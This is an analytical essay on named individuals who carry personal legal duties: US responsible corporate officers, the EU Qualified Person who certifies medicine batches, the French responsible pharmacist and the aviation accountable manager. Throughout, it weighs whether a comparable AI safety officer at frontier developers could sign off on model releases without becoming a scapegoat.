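# Personal legal accountability for named responsible persons, and whether it would suit an AI safety officer

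## Why law sometimes names one responsible person

Most safety law applies to companies. In a few industries, the law also requires the company to name to a regulator one individual who answers for a stated safety task. A medicine maker in the European Union must have a Qualified Person, an expert who certifies each batch before the company may sell it. An airline must have an accountable manager, who has the authority to pay for its activities and ensure that staff carry them out according to the rules. A UK bank must have senior managers, each approved by a regulator and holding a written statement of their responsibilities. All of these people have a personal duty, meaning a legal obligation separate from the company's.

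Lawmakers could likewise require a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to name an AI safety officer, who would judge whether a model is safe enough to use or release and be legally accountable for that judgment. This could give the officer power, because colleagues would know that someone who risks a personal penalty has a good reason to withhold a signature. But if the chief executive can go ahead without the signature, the officer may become a scapegoat, whom the authorities punish for an outcome he or she could not prevent.

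### Company liability and personal liability

A company is a person in law, but it can act and think only through its officers, managers and employees (Library of Congress, 2025). Courts therefore need a rule about whose conduct counts as the company's. In the United States, a corporation is guilty of the federal crimes that its employees or agents commit in its interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*. English law is narrower. The person who acted must have been a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, a proposal by the lawyer Darryl Slabe (2026).

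Individuals in the company are liable too, but ordinarily only for their own part. According to the Congressional Research Service, officers are liable for crimes they commit themselves, conspire in or help others commit. An executive who only ran the department where the wrongdoing occurred is usually not liable on any of these grounds. A personal duty closes this gap by making the individual answerable for their own task, while the company remains liable.

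The type of sanction matters as much as the target. In a civil case the injured party sues for damages, which Slabe says move money between two parties and leave open whether the conduct was wrong. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and it can fine people, restrict what they may do, or ban them from the industry. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction carries public condemnation and sometimes prison. A company cannot go to prison. It can often repay an officer's fine through an indemnity, a promise to cover legal costs or penalties, unless the law forbids that, but it cannot serve the officer's sentence or lift a ban. A well-paid executive may well fear a ban more than a fine.

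### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

An old complaint about company fines is that shareholders pay them, while the manager responsible for the violation may keep their salary and bonus. When Congress rewrote American food and drug law in 1938, a House committee reported that some manufacturers treated the existing penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". The Supreme Court repeated the phrase in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

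American prosecutors still reason this way. Magellan Diagnostics, a device maker, pleaded guilty in 2024 for concealing a fault that made its blood tests show too little lead, potentially for tens of thousands of children and other patients. It paid a $28.1 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and $9.3 million in compensation. The government then pursued three of its officers. In *United States v. Winslow*, Johnson, a former enforcement lawyer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the official reasoning that a company plea and a fine sometimes do not deter enough.

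That rationale does not prove an effect. Shareholders who lose money can dismiss managers, and Slabe argues that a corporate conviction already affects officers because their careers and reputations are at stake. The rationale is strongest when owners are passive or when managers have collected their rewards long before the harm is discovered.

Another reason is that so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980 and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017). At an AI company, one team might train a model, another test it and a third build the safeguards, while an executive sets the launch date. Each could truthfully say that the others mattered more. If the law punishes individuals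 anyway, it may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome. If it punishes only the organisation, it treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

Thompson argues that individuals can still be to blame. He holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because everyone in the chain could say it, and then no one would be responsible. He also argues that officials who say "I had no choice" usually had options but disliked them. But he concedes that even after every individual has received a fair share of blame, the harm can be far larger than the sum of their faults.

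Thompson's remedy is for the organisation to appoint specific people to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes, before the next failure. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, and Thompson admits that the two conflict, because the best information comes from years spent inside the organisation and from friendly colleagues. He also insists on creating new offices and thinks that adding a line to existing job descriptions is not enough. The overseers would answer for how well they do a defined job, which is much narrower than answering for whatever harm the organisation causes, and easier to defend as fair.

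After the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) found that top bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The UK already had a register of approved individuals, but in practice it gave nobody a meaningful responsibility, so regulators rarely had a case against anyone senior. The Commission wanted one senior individual to hold each key responsibility, and to remain responsible even if that person delegated the work or a committee took the decision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority agreed, and its 2013 response proposed a named individual for each key risk.

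An executive who has no assigned duty to know about a problem may be legally safer not asking. Assigning that duty in advance can remove this advantage, because failing to find out can then itself be the breach. Thompson argues similarly about moral responsibility that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and that it is enough that the executive should have expected mistakes of that kind.

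### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a person is liable only if something was wrong with their conduct or state of mind. The fault may be intention, knowledge, recklessness (taking a risk one is aware of) or negligence (taking less care than a competent person would). A rule that makes a manager liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach is fault-based. Under strict liability, a person is liable if the forbidden result occurs, however careful they were.

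In American food and drug law, prosecutors need no proof of intent for the lesser offence, a misdemeanour, while one route to a felony requires an intent to defraud or mislead, as Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) sets out. An offence can also depend on fault but require the defendant to disprove it. In the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Slabe takes as his model for AI companies, the prosecution proves that an associated person committed fraud to benefit the organisation. The organisation must then prove that its precautions were reasonable.

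### Liability that follows from position

The law can hold someone accountable without requiring anyone to name that person beforehand. The clearest example is the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, which rests on two Supreme Court cases.

The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted the president on all three counts. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it read the statute as applying to the company, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1943. The majority reasoned that a corporation acts only through individuals, and that Congress had chosen to place the risk on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation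 to a public danger". Such a person, the majority said, can at least find out about the conditions that the law sets, unlike the public. The majority refused to define which employees stand in that relation and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich even knew of the shipments.

The second case, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned rodents in food warehouses. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found an infestation in the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found it improved but still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to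 "dependable subordinates", that after the FDA's letter about Baltimore he had checked that a vice president was dealing with it, and that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and stated the test more carefully than it had in 1943. The government must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It does not have to show that he knew about the violation. A defendant who claims he was "powerless" must bring some evidence, but the government still has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. Park could not escape liability by pointing to delegation, because he had learned from the Philadelphia letter that his system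 was failing, and largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities.

Lawyers usually call this strict liability, a label that is right about knowledge but fits less well on power. The majority spoke of "some measure of blameworthiness", and Justice Stewart, dissenting, said that the majority's standard was the language of negligence and that he agreed with it. He objected that the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to convict Park if they found him responsible, without telling them what responsible meant. As written, the *Park* test should spare a scapegoat who lacked power. In practice, this depends on how broadly the jury interprets an executive's power, because a company president could nearly always have done something more.

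*The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) found that prosecutors had largely used the doctrine against people they accused of knowledge or involvement, but warns that no formal rule limits them to such cases. The penalties can be far heavier than Park's. In 2011 three former executives of the device maker Synthes received prison sentences of five to nine months over an illegal product test, though they had not admitted a knowing violation, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability* (2011). But a White House executive order of May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, describes strict liability regulatory crimes as "disfavored". It also encourages agencies to use civil and administrative enforcement where they can, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement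 Review* (2026).

### Six parts of a regime

Any arrangement that puts a duty on an individual has to settle six things. The American doctrine settles them as follows.

| Part | What the law must settle | The answer in *Dotterweich* and *Park* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Which individual carries the duty, and who picks that person | No advance naming. A jury decides afterwards who stood in a responsible relation to the violation |
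| Duty | What the person must do | Find and correct violations and, above all, set up measures that prevent them |
| Power | What the person can order, pay for or stop | Authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation |
| Fault | What counts as falling short | Failure to use that authority. Knowledge is unnecessary |
| Sanction | What the person stands to lose | In 1975, up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both for a first offence without intent |
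| Protection | What shields a person who acts properly | The claim of powerlessness, and the government's burden of proof. No job security |

A heavy sanction may be fair for someone with wide power and a clear duty, and grossly unfair for someone with neither. Naming a person in advance changes whether power or duty comes first. Under the American doctrine, the court looks for a person who had power and then asks what he or she did with it. In a naming regime, the duty comes first, often assigned to someone the company chooses, and the power may never follow. But the named person knows about the duty before anything goes wrong and can ask for staff and authority or turn the job down, an opportunity Dotterweich and Park did not have.

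### The person who decides and the person who checks

Park ran the business, and his job gave him the power to fix the warehouses. Many safety staff instead work in a control function, a role such as compliance or safety that checks or advises on other people's decisions. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the bank executives who best understood the risks were sometimes cut off from the board or lacked the status to speak up. It therefore recommended giving the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board and much stronger protection of their independence.

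The pleas in the Magellan case show the same division. Johnson reports that the chief executive and the chief operating officer pleaded guilty to putting a misbranded device on the market. The director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs pleaded guilty to making false statements to the FDA in her filings. She controlled what she told the regulator, regardless of who decided on sales.

This suggests that, by default, the law can fairly hold checkers responsible for assessing honestly and for passing bad news to those who can act on it. To hold them responsible for the release itself, the law would have to give them a veto that the rest of the company cannot lawfully override, which would make them decision-makers on that one question. Naming a checker without a veto may even make things worse, since a chief executive can point to the safety officer when a regulator asks who was responsible.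 The law could also name both people, the chief executive for the decision to release a model and the safety officer for the assessment behind it.

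## The Qualified Person who certifies each batch of medicine

Under European medicines law, the Qualified Person (QP) can block the release of a batch by refusing to certify it, but need not run the factory or choose what it makes. The QP certifies a batch by signing a statement that it meets requirements set in advance. Lawmakers created the role in the 1970s, and it has since had to adapt as production spread across international supply chains.

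### From the 1975 directive to the present law

The European Community's first medicines directive, passed in 1965 after the thalidomide disaster, required companies to obtain approval before selling a medicine. Approval applies to the product in general and does not show whether a particular batch matches what the regulator approved. Directive 75/319/EEC, of May 1975, addressed that problem by requiring manufacturers to have a Qualified Person (QP).

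In 2001 the EU merged its medicines laws into one code, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001). Under Article 48, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Article 49 sets the qualifications, and Article 50 let people already doing the work when the 1975 directive took effect continue without those qualifications. Article 52 covers discipline.

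Article 51 requires the QP to ensure that the company has made and checked each batch according to national law and the marketing authorisation, and then to certify this in a register. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's approval of the medicine, which fixes its ingredients, manufacturing method and test limits. After certification, a batch imported from outside the EU can move between member states without new laboratory checks if the QP's signed control reports travel with it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to want the signature trusted.

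The practical detail is in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for running a medicine factory. This version took effect on 15 April 2016. The Commission rewrote the annex because supply chains had become global and member states were interpreting parts of the old version differently.

The EU is replacing the 2001 code. Parliament approved the reform in November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, as the professional society RAPS reported in *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The Council of the EU's compromise text of February 2026 gives member states 24 months to switch over, so the 2001 rules should govern QPs until December 2028. The reform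 keeps the duty to certify each batch almost word for word. It changes the rules on where the QP lives, how far a suspension reaches and who supervises small production sites far from the main factory.

### One batch, from records to release

For a hypothetical batch of 500 mg paracetamol tablets, a factory in India makes the active substance, a plant in the EU presses the tablets, and a contractor in another member state packs them into blisters. These steps follow Annex 16.

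The work starts well before the tablets are made. The company must document its whole supply chain for the QP, preferably as a diagram, including the makers of starting and packaging materials and the subcontractors for critical steps. Someone must audit the Indian factory, and the report must be available to the QP. The company must also agree in writing with the other sites on who does what.

During production, staff record each step and the checks they make. A laboratory then tests samples against the finished product specification, the list of limits in the marketing authorisation. One limit might be how far the amount of paracetamol in a tablet may differ from 500 mg. The QP need not do any of this work, but needs to know whether the records are complete, the results are within the limits and staff have properly investigated anything unusual.

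The packing contractor must have a QP too, because every manufacturing site in the EU needs at least one. That QP signs a short document, called a confirmation, declaring that the packing stage complied with GMP and with the agreement between the sites. The confirmation also identifies the product, the batch, the manufacturing stage and the agreement. By signing it, the QP takes responsibility for that stage. The QP who certifies the finished batch can share responsibility with the packing site's QP or assume all of it, but any sharing must be set out in a document that all parties have agreed to.

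Suppose a dryer ran hotter than the marketing authorisation allows. The QP may still certify the batch, but only if the active substance, the other ingredients, the packaging and the tablets all meet their registered specifications. Staff must investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause, and assess the risk and conclude that the effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. They must also consider adding the batch to the company's long-term storage tests. For biological medicines, the Commission warns that any departure from the approved process can affect safety in unexpected ways.

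This exception is for accidents, so a company that wants to keep running the dryer hotter may have to apply to change the marketing authorisation. The exception's boundaries have caused confusion, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has had to clarify the QP's role in such cases, according to the trade report *Unexpected deviation*. A QP has little discretion over a tablet that fails its test, but must judge what counts as "negligible", so a sales director who wants to change the QP's mind is more likely to dispute that judgment.

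Once satisfied, the QP signs the register. The certificate declares that all manufacturing stages of the batch were "in full compliance" with EU GMP requirements and, for batches sold in the EU, with the marketing authorisation. Until the QP signs, the tablets stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another site that the regulator has approved. The company must have safeguards to keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock, such as separate storage and labels or a lock in the warehouse software. Where a QP certifies remotely, only the QP may have editing access to the certification function, according to *EU-GMP: Is remote QP Batch Certification/Confirmation allowed?*. The warehouse may move the tablets to saleable stock only after certification, and it should receive formal notice that the batch has been certified.

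The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. If the tablets later prove defective, investigators can quickly identify every QP who certified the batch or confirmed a stage of it.

If the finished tablets come from outside the EU, the QP must ensure that a laboratory in a member state has analysed them in full, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. The importer may use samples taken at the foreign factory, but must justify this scientifically and periodically check them against samples taken after arrival. An inspector at the UK medicines regulator explained in the MHRA Inspectorate's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017) that these checks should be random and that the foreign manufacturer should not know beforehand which batch the importer will choose.

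### What the QP may delegate

Under Annex 16, the QP must personally ensure only three things: that the company's manufacturing authorisation (its licence to make medicines) permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties under national law, and that the certification is in the register. The QP may delegate another 21 tasks, which include nearly all the substantive work, to trained staff or outside parties.

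| Subject | Number of tasks | What the QP must ensure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials and suppliers | 6 | The supply chain is documented, and ingredients and packaging come from approved sources and meet their standards |
| Sites and methods | 7 | Sites have had their audits, agreements are in place, staff have training, and production follows GMP and the marketing authorisation |
| Records and results of this batch | 3 | Records are complete, test results meet the specification, and investigations have gone far enough |
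| Changes and later evidence | 3 | Process changes, storage tests, complaints and recalls give no reason to withhold certification |
| Packs and shipping | 2 | Anti-counterfeiting features are on the packs where required, and transport arrangements are suitable |

A QP who delegates a task remains responsible for it. The Commission accepts that a QP has to rely on the company's quality system (its procedures, records and internal checks), but the QP should have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". For example, a QP who accepts a colleague's word that a supplier is sound needs some current reason to believe that the colleague is able to judge that.

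The rules on outside audits give an example of such a reason. If a consultant audits the Indian factory, the consultant's report should detail what they examined. The QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and should have access to the documents behind it. If the audited work could critically affect quality, the QP should know the outcome before certifying the batches concerned. The audits must also be repeated, at intervals that depend on the risk. For active substances, there is a separate signed statement called the QP declaration. *QP Declaration* reports that EMA has published guidance on how this statement should reflect third-party audits.

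In the *Park* case, delegation failed as a defence because of an earlier warning. Annex 16 contains much the same idea, but as an instruction the QP receives in advance. If something goes wrong, a QP who delegated has a reasonable answer if they kept checking, but not if they ignored a bad audit.

The European QP Association, which represents people in the role, welcomed the clearer distinction between personal and delegable tasks but had concerns about how some provisions would work in practice, according to *Revised Annex 16*. Delegation makes the job possible, since nobody could personally verify 21 subjects across several countries for every batch, but it also means that the certificate is based mostly on other people's statements.

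Annex 16 also limits the QP's responsibility by giving ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime to the holder of the marketing authorisation, usually the company that markets it. The QP is responsible for whether a particular batch was made and checked as the law and the authorisation require. If paracetamol itself turned out to have a previously unknown side effect, a QP who had certified the batches correctly would not have failed in that duty.

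### Who the QP is, and who pays

A Qualified Person needs a degree or equivalent from a course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. A course of three and a half years is enough if the person then completes at least a year of practical training and passes a university-level examination. The studies must cover 12 basic subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology.

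The candidate also needs at least two years of practical experience analysing medicines and testing their quality at licensed manufacturers. A five-year degree reduces this to one year, and a six-year degree to six months. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, the national authority must then register or approve the QP, depending on the country.

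The reform moves these conditions into an annex of the new directive, but they offer companies no "real relief", according to the trade report *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. The February text also requires the company and the QP to ensure that the QP's experience suits the types of product to be certified. Someone who has spent a career on tablets may know too little about a gene therapy to judge whether a deviation matters.

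The manufacturer or importer chooses the QP and pays for the work. The 2001 directive uses the word "services" for what the QP provides, which allows for a contractor as well as an employee. An individual who holds the manufacturing authorisation and has the right qualifications may even act as his or her own QP. The directive requires the company to enable the QP to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities, but it sets no rules on the QP's pay, bonus, rank or reporting line.

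GMP Publishing's *EMA Q&A on remote batch certification and QP residency* reports EMA's explanation that EU law set no common rule on where a QP must live, though some countries had their own. The new directive requires the QP to reside and operate in the Union, which should at least keep the person within reach of an EU regulator.

### When the QP refuses

A Qualified Person can block a batch simply by not certifying it. The company may not release a batch without certification, and the chief executive cannot sign in the Qualified Person's place. The company can investigate further and return with better evidence, or it can destroy the batch.

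The company may also be able to ask another QP. Only a QP of a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation may certify, so the company cannot hire an outsider for one signature. But many manufacturers have several QPs, and neither the directive's articles on manufacturing nor Annex 16 forbids asking a second after the first has refused. The second QP ought to see the same records and take account of the same deviations, and would become responsible for the batch by signing, which should make most people careful. The law requires a register of certified batches but not of refusals, so an inspector who reads only the register cannot tell how often the company's QPs have refused to certify a batch, or whether another QP later certified it.

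A QP who refuses to certify a batch has little protection. If the company replaces its QP unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. This may prompt awkward questions, but the directive gives the regulator no express power to block the dismissal. National employment law may help, as may the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers medicines law and forbids retaliation against people who report breaches. However, a QP who merely declines to sign may not have reported anything. A QP therefore has a strong veto over the batch but only about as much job security as other staff, or less if he or she is a contractor.

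### What the QP stands to lose

Article 52 requires member states to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. Member states may also suspend a QP temporarily as soon as proceedings begin, before anyone has established a failure. Suspension is a serious sanction in itself because QPs make their living by signing certificates.

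The articles on the QP set no fines or prison terms, so these depend on national law. Under Germany's Medicines Act, a person who puts an unsafe medicine on the market faces up to three years in prison, or up to one year if negligent, and a court may impose a fine instead. These offences are not specific to QPs, but they could apply to one who certified the product. The UK kept the role after leaving the EU, and its Human Medicines Regulations 2012 let the regulator bar a company from using a QP who fails to carry out their duties adequately. QPs have faced disciplinary and criminal proceedings.

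The new directive closes a possible gap by applying a QP's suspension to every manufacturing authorisation concerned. A contract QP who served four companies could not be suspended at one and keep certifying at the other three.

### The French *pharmacien responsable*

French law places the responsible person much higher in the company. Under the Public Health Code, a pharmaceutical company must have a *pharmacien responsable* (responsible pharmacist) who is part of its management. In a public limited company, the pharmacist must hold an executive office, such as chief executive or deputy chief executive. The pharmacist organises and supervises all pharmaceutical operations, including manufacturing, advertising, monitoring of side effects, distribution and recalls. He or she is personally responsible for following the rules on these activities, and the company may also be liable.

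The Code also covers two matters that the EU directive does not. The *pharmacien responsable* takes part in the deliberations of the company's governing bodies, including those about the budget, when they could affect his or her duties. An ordinary QP may be several levels below the people who set the budget. If management and the pharmacist disagree about a rule that protects public health, the pharmacist must inform the French medicines agency.

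The French model also has drawbacks. A deputy chief executive who wants the company to meet its sales targets may be less inclined to hold up a batch than a QP with no commercial role. Thompson described this conflict between independence and inside knowledge. The pharmacist also has so many duties that, in a large company, they have to rely heavily on other pharmacists, which brings back the problem of well-founded reliance one level up. The French arrangement seems most useful when a company gives its quality department too little money and staff, but a specialist with a veto and no share in the profits may do better when executives put sales first.

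### Why the signature can work

Much of the QP's strength comes from what the law requires them to decide. A regulator has already approved the product, the process and the test limits, so the QP checks a batch against these and does not have to decide whether the medicine is safe enough for society. Two competent QPs who look at the same records should usually agree, and a manager who wants a different answer has to dispute a measurement or a documented fact. Someone certifying an AI model would have no comparably settled specification to check it against.

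The default also favours the QP, because the batch stays in quarantine until the company satisfies them. In many other control functions, the checker has to persuade a busy executive to stop something already under way. Delaying a batch costs the company money, which gives it a reason to produce complete records and sort out problems early, but also a reason to put pressure on the QP.

EMA has also stated that QPs have no formal role under EU law for batches that are not made in the EU, imported into it or intended for its market. GMP Publishing's *EMA: Q&A on QP Certification Without Physical EU Import* reports that release documents for such batches should not refer to EU legislation. No EU inspector checks that activity, so a certificate that cited EU law would wrongly suggest EU oversight.

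### Where the signature weakens

Testing a batch against its specification protects patients only from dangers that someone foresaw. In 2018 European regulators recalled many blood pressure medicines containing valsartan after learning that the active substance from a Chinese manufacturer contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Investigators linked the impurity to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. Routine tests did not cover it, so QPs could have certified affected batches for years while doing what Annex 16 required. Punishing a QP for this would have been unfair, and the veto didn't help, because nobody knew about the impurity.

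Long supply chains cause a different difficulty. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, says manufacturing has become complex and spread over many sites, especially for biological and personalised medicines, while the QP still holds a unique legal responsibility for the batch. Each additional site brings another audit report, another agreement and perhaps another confirmation from a colleague the QP has never met. If a supplier falsifies its records skilfully, the certifying QP may have no realistic way to find out. EMA has responded by asking for more documentation. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA: New Q&A on Supply Chain Traceability*, the company must now be able to show the entire supply chain of the medicine and its active substance. This helps a QP notice a missing audit but is less useful for detecting a false one.

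The reform will add further to the QP's responsibilities. It allows a central factory to carry out some manufacturing or testing steps at decentralised sites, which could be in hospitals, under the responsibility of the central site's QP. Under the Council of the EU's text, that QP must supervise these sites, audit them regularly with periodic visits, and send the authorities a yearly list of changes. The QP's resources must match the number of sites and their activity, evidently to prevent overload. The QP must also have access to the sites' premises, electronic systems and documents. If anything at a decentralised site affects quality or safety, the QP and the holder of the marketing authorisation must both inform the authorities without undue delay. This is an explicit duty to go to the regulator, like the one in France, but it covers only decentralised manufacturing.

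A contract QP with several clients may be more willing to lose one of them than an employee is to lose a job, and may have seen how other companies handle the same problem. But a contractor who visits twice a month may not know the factory well and depends more on what the permanent staff choose to show. The company can also let a contract lapse more easily than it can dismiss an employee. Under Annex 16, every QP should have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for. A contractor who lacks the time to gain that knowledge should not be signing, but the client decides how many hours to pay for.

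All QPs can face commercial pressure, whether they are employees or contractors. Rabus, in *The QP should decide or lessons learned*, describes the QP as personally liable and asks what business demands a company may make of someone whose decisions can become a "tightrope walk". A manager can apply pressure just by pointing out that a hospital is waiting, that the deviation looks like one the QP accepted last year, or that a competitor would have shipped by now. Some of these arguments may be right, since refusing a sound batch of a scarce medicine can also harm patients. A written specification helps with the easy cases. In harder cases, the QP needs time, good information and some confidence that they will keep their job. The directive mainly secures the information.

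Regulators may also loosen the timing of certification for some products. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that regulators plan to revise the GMP rules for medical gases and will consider remote or retrospective certification, taking account of process risks and the QP's availability. A QP certifying remotely could still veto a batch. If retrospective certification let a company supply the gas before the QP signed, the QP could still report a bad batch and help to recall it, but could no longer keep it from the first patients.

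## The accountable manager in aviation

A Qualified Person can stop a bad batch just before it leaves quarantine. In aviation, an engineer can similarly refuse to sign an aircraft back into service after maintenance, and a captain can refuse to fly. But neither can fix a shortage of engineers or a schedule that leaves crews exhausted, because those problems come from spending decisions made months earlier. Aviation law therefore also requires a named person who controls the money. This accountable manager is usually the chief executive, and the safety specialists answer to him or her.

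### Naming the person who can pay

The EU rule for airlines is ORO.GEN.210, which EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, publishes with its own guidance. Every operator must name an accountable manager with enough authority to make sure that its activities are paid for and follow the rules. The manager is also responsible for an effective management system. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), lists what the system must contain, including a safety policy, a process for finding hazards and reducing risks, trained staff, and a compliance function that reports its findings to the accountable manager. The manager must also have "direct safety accountability".

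Under ORO.GEN.210, an accountable manager must have the power to carry out the duties of the post, which is meant to prevent people from being held responsible for things they cannot control. An accountable manager who says that there was no budget for enough engineers is therefore admitting either to a bad decision or to never having had the authority that the post requires. If the airline cannot afford to carry out all its activities properly, it must fly less. Under this approach, the named person at a frontier developer would be whoever divides staff and computing power between safety testing and other work.

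The accountable manager need not be the chief executive. If someone else holds the post, the regulator should, under EASA's guidance, be assured that this person has direct access to the chief executive and the necessary funding for air operations. But the guidance is not legally binding, and the company can cut the budget the year after the regulator finds it adequate.

The same idea appears across the industry in different wording. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* covers continuing airworthiness management organisations, which plan the inspections and repairs that keep aircraft fit to fly. The UK CAA's *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements* gives the guidance for manufacturers. The global standard is Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, revised in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), applicable from 26 November 2026. The American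 rule is in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015). ICAO and the United States call the person an "accountable executive".

| Rule | Organisations | What the named person must control | What the named person must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORO.GEN.210 | Airlines and other operators | Authority to ensure that activities can be financed and carried out to the rules | No set standard |
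| CAMO.A.305 | Airworthiness management | Corporate authority over financing, and a duty to ensure that all necessary resources are available | A "basic understanding" of the regulation |
| 21.A.145 guidance | Manufacturers | Corporate authority over production, and responsibility for its resources | Enough to answer the regulator on major issues and make improvements |
| ICAO Annex 19 | Airlines, manufacturers, airports, air traffic services and others | Accountability for an effective safety management system | No set standard |
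| 14 CFR Part 5 | US airlines, charter operators and many manufacturers | Final authority over operations, and control of their money and staff | No set standard |

The American wording requires the executive to have the most power, because they must control the money and the staff, not just have the authority to ensure that others provide them. Large US airlines already have to comply with the current version. Existing charter operators and many manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

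Annex 19 is vaguer about money but clearer about delegation. ICAO defines an accountability as an obligation that may not be delegated, and a responsibility as a function that may be. An accountable executive can therefore have others run the safety system but must still answer for whether it works. Annex 19 binds governments, which can notify ICAO of differences in their own rules, so a company's duties come from the national or EU rules that implement it.

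CAMO.A.305 also requires an airline that manages its own airworthiness to have the same accountable manager for airworthiness as for its operations. Without this rule, the airline could name a middle manager as accountable for airworthiness while its chief executive kept control of the maintenance budget.

### The signed commitment

The accountable manager signs a statement that the operator will always follow the rules and its own manuals, and must also endorse the safety policy. In the United States, this policy must include a clear statement about providing the resources for the safety system, and a code of ethics that makes safety the organisation's highest priority.

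The accountable manager's signature is a promise about future conduct, whereas a QP signs the register to certify facts about a batch that already exists. An inspector cannot tell on the day whether the manager's promise will be kept, so North Macedonia's CAA (2026) checks the policy in stages. Its inspectors check first that the policy is signed and contains the right commitments, then that it is readable and fits the particular operator, and then that the operator reviews it periodically. They also assess whether it is effective. A company can easily pass the early stages with a borrowed template.

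The signature may matter more after something has gone wrong, because a chief executive who personally promised the resources will find it hard to argue that safety spending was someone else's responsibility.

### Post-holders and direct access

Under ORO.GEN.210, the operator must also nominate one or more people to ensure that it follows the rules, and they are "ultimately responsible to the accountable manager". At an airline, these post-holders, as the industry calls them, run flight operations, crew training, ground operations and continuing airworthiness. They are senior specialists with line authority, so they make most of the decisions that affect a particular flight.

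The compliance monitoring manager organises the audits and has a control function. Under EASA's guidance, this person should have direct access to the accountable manager and to every part of the operator, and should not also be a post-holder. Auditors should not audit work they are responsible for. The accountable manager may also serve as compliance monitoring manager, if competent to do so, at an operator with up to 20 full-time staff, unless its activities are unusually complex or risky.

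The safety manager also has a control function. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, the safety manager helps identify and analyse hazards, monitors agreed actions, reports on safety performance, arranges training, gives advice, and makes sure internal investigations are started and concluded. The list does not include the power to stop a flight or spend money. This is the aviation role that most resembles a head of safety at an AI company, but lawmakers placed the main accountability on the accountable manager.

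Direct access to the accountable manager makes up for the missing power. For airworthiness, the manager must ensure that the post-holders and the people who run compliance and safety have this access, so that they can keep him or her properly informed. Because the duty is the manager's, he or she has a poor excuse if an assistant or a finance director filtered out a warning. However, access only guarantees a hearing. If the manager does not act on a reported danger, the person who raised it has no further step inside the company unless the board or the chief executive will listen.

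### From an engineer's concern to a budget

Suppose an engineer notices that a type of hydraulic pump is wearing out well before its scheduled replacement. She can replace the pump on the aircraft she is working on, or refuse to sign the release until someone does. But replacing pumps early across the fleet would cost €2 million a year, and she cannot authorise that spending, so she files a report.

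The safety manager looks for similar cases and makes sure someone estimates how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. EASA's sample risk register has columns for the existing controls, the risk before and after further action, and the person who owns each action. A larger organisation may pass the problem to a safety action group of managers, supervisors and operational staff, like the one in EASA's aircrew training rules, *Regulation (EU) 2020/2193*. This group can change a procedure or an inspection interval, but spending €2 million will probably need approval from someone more senior.

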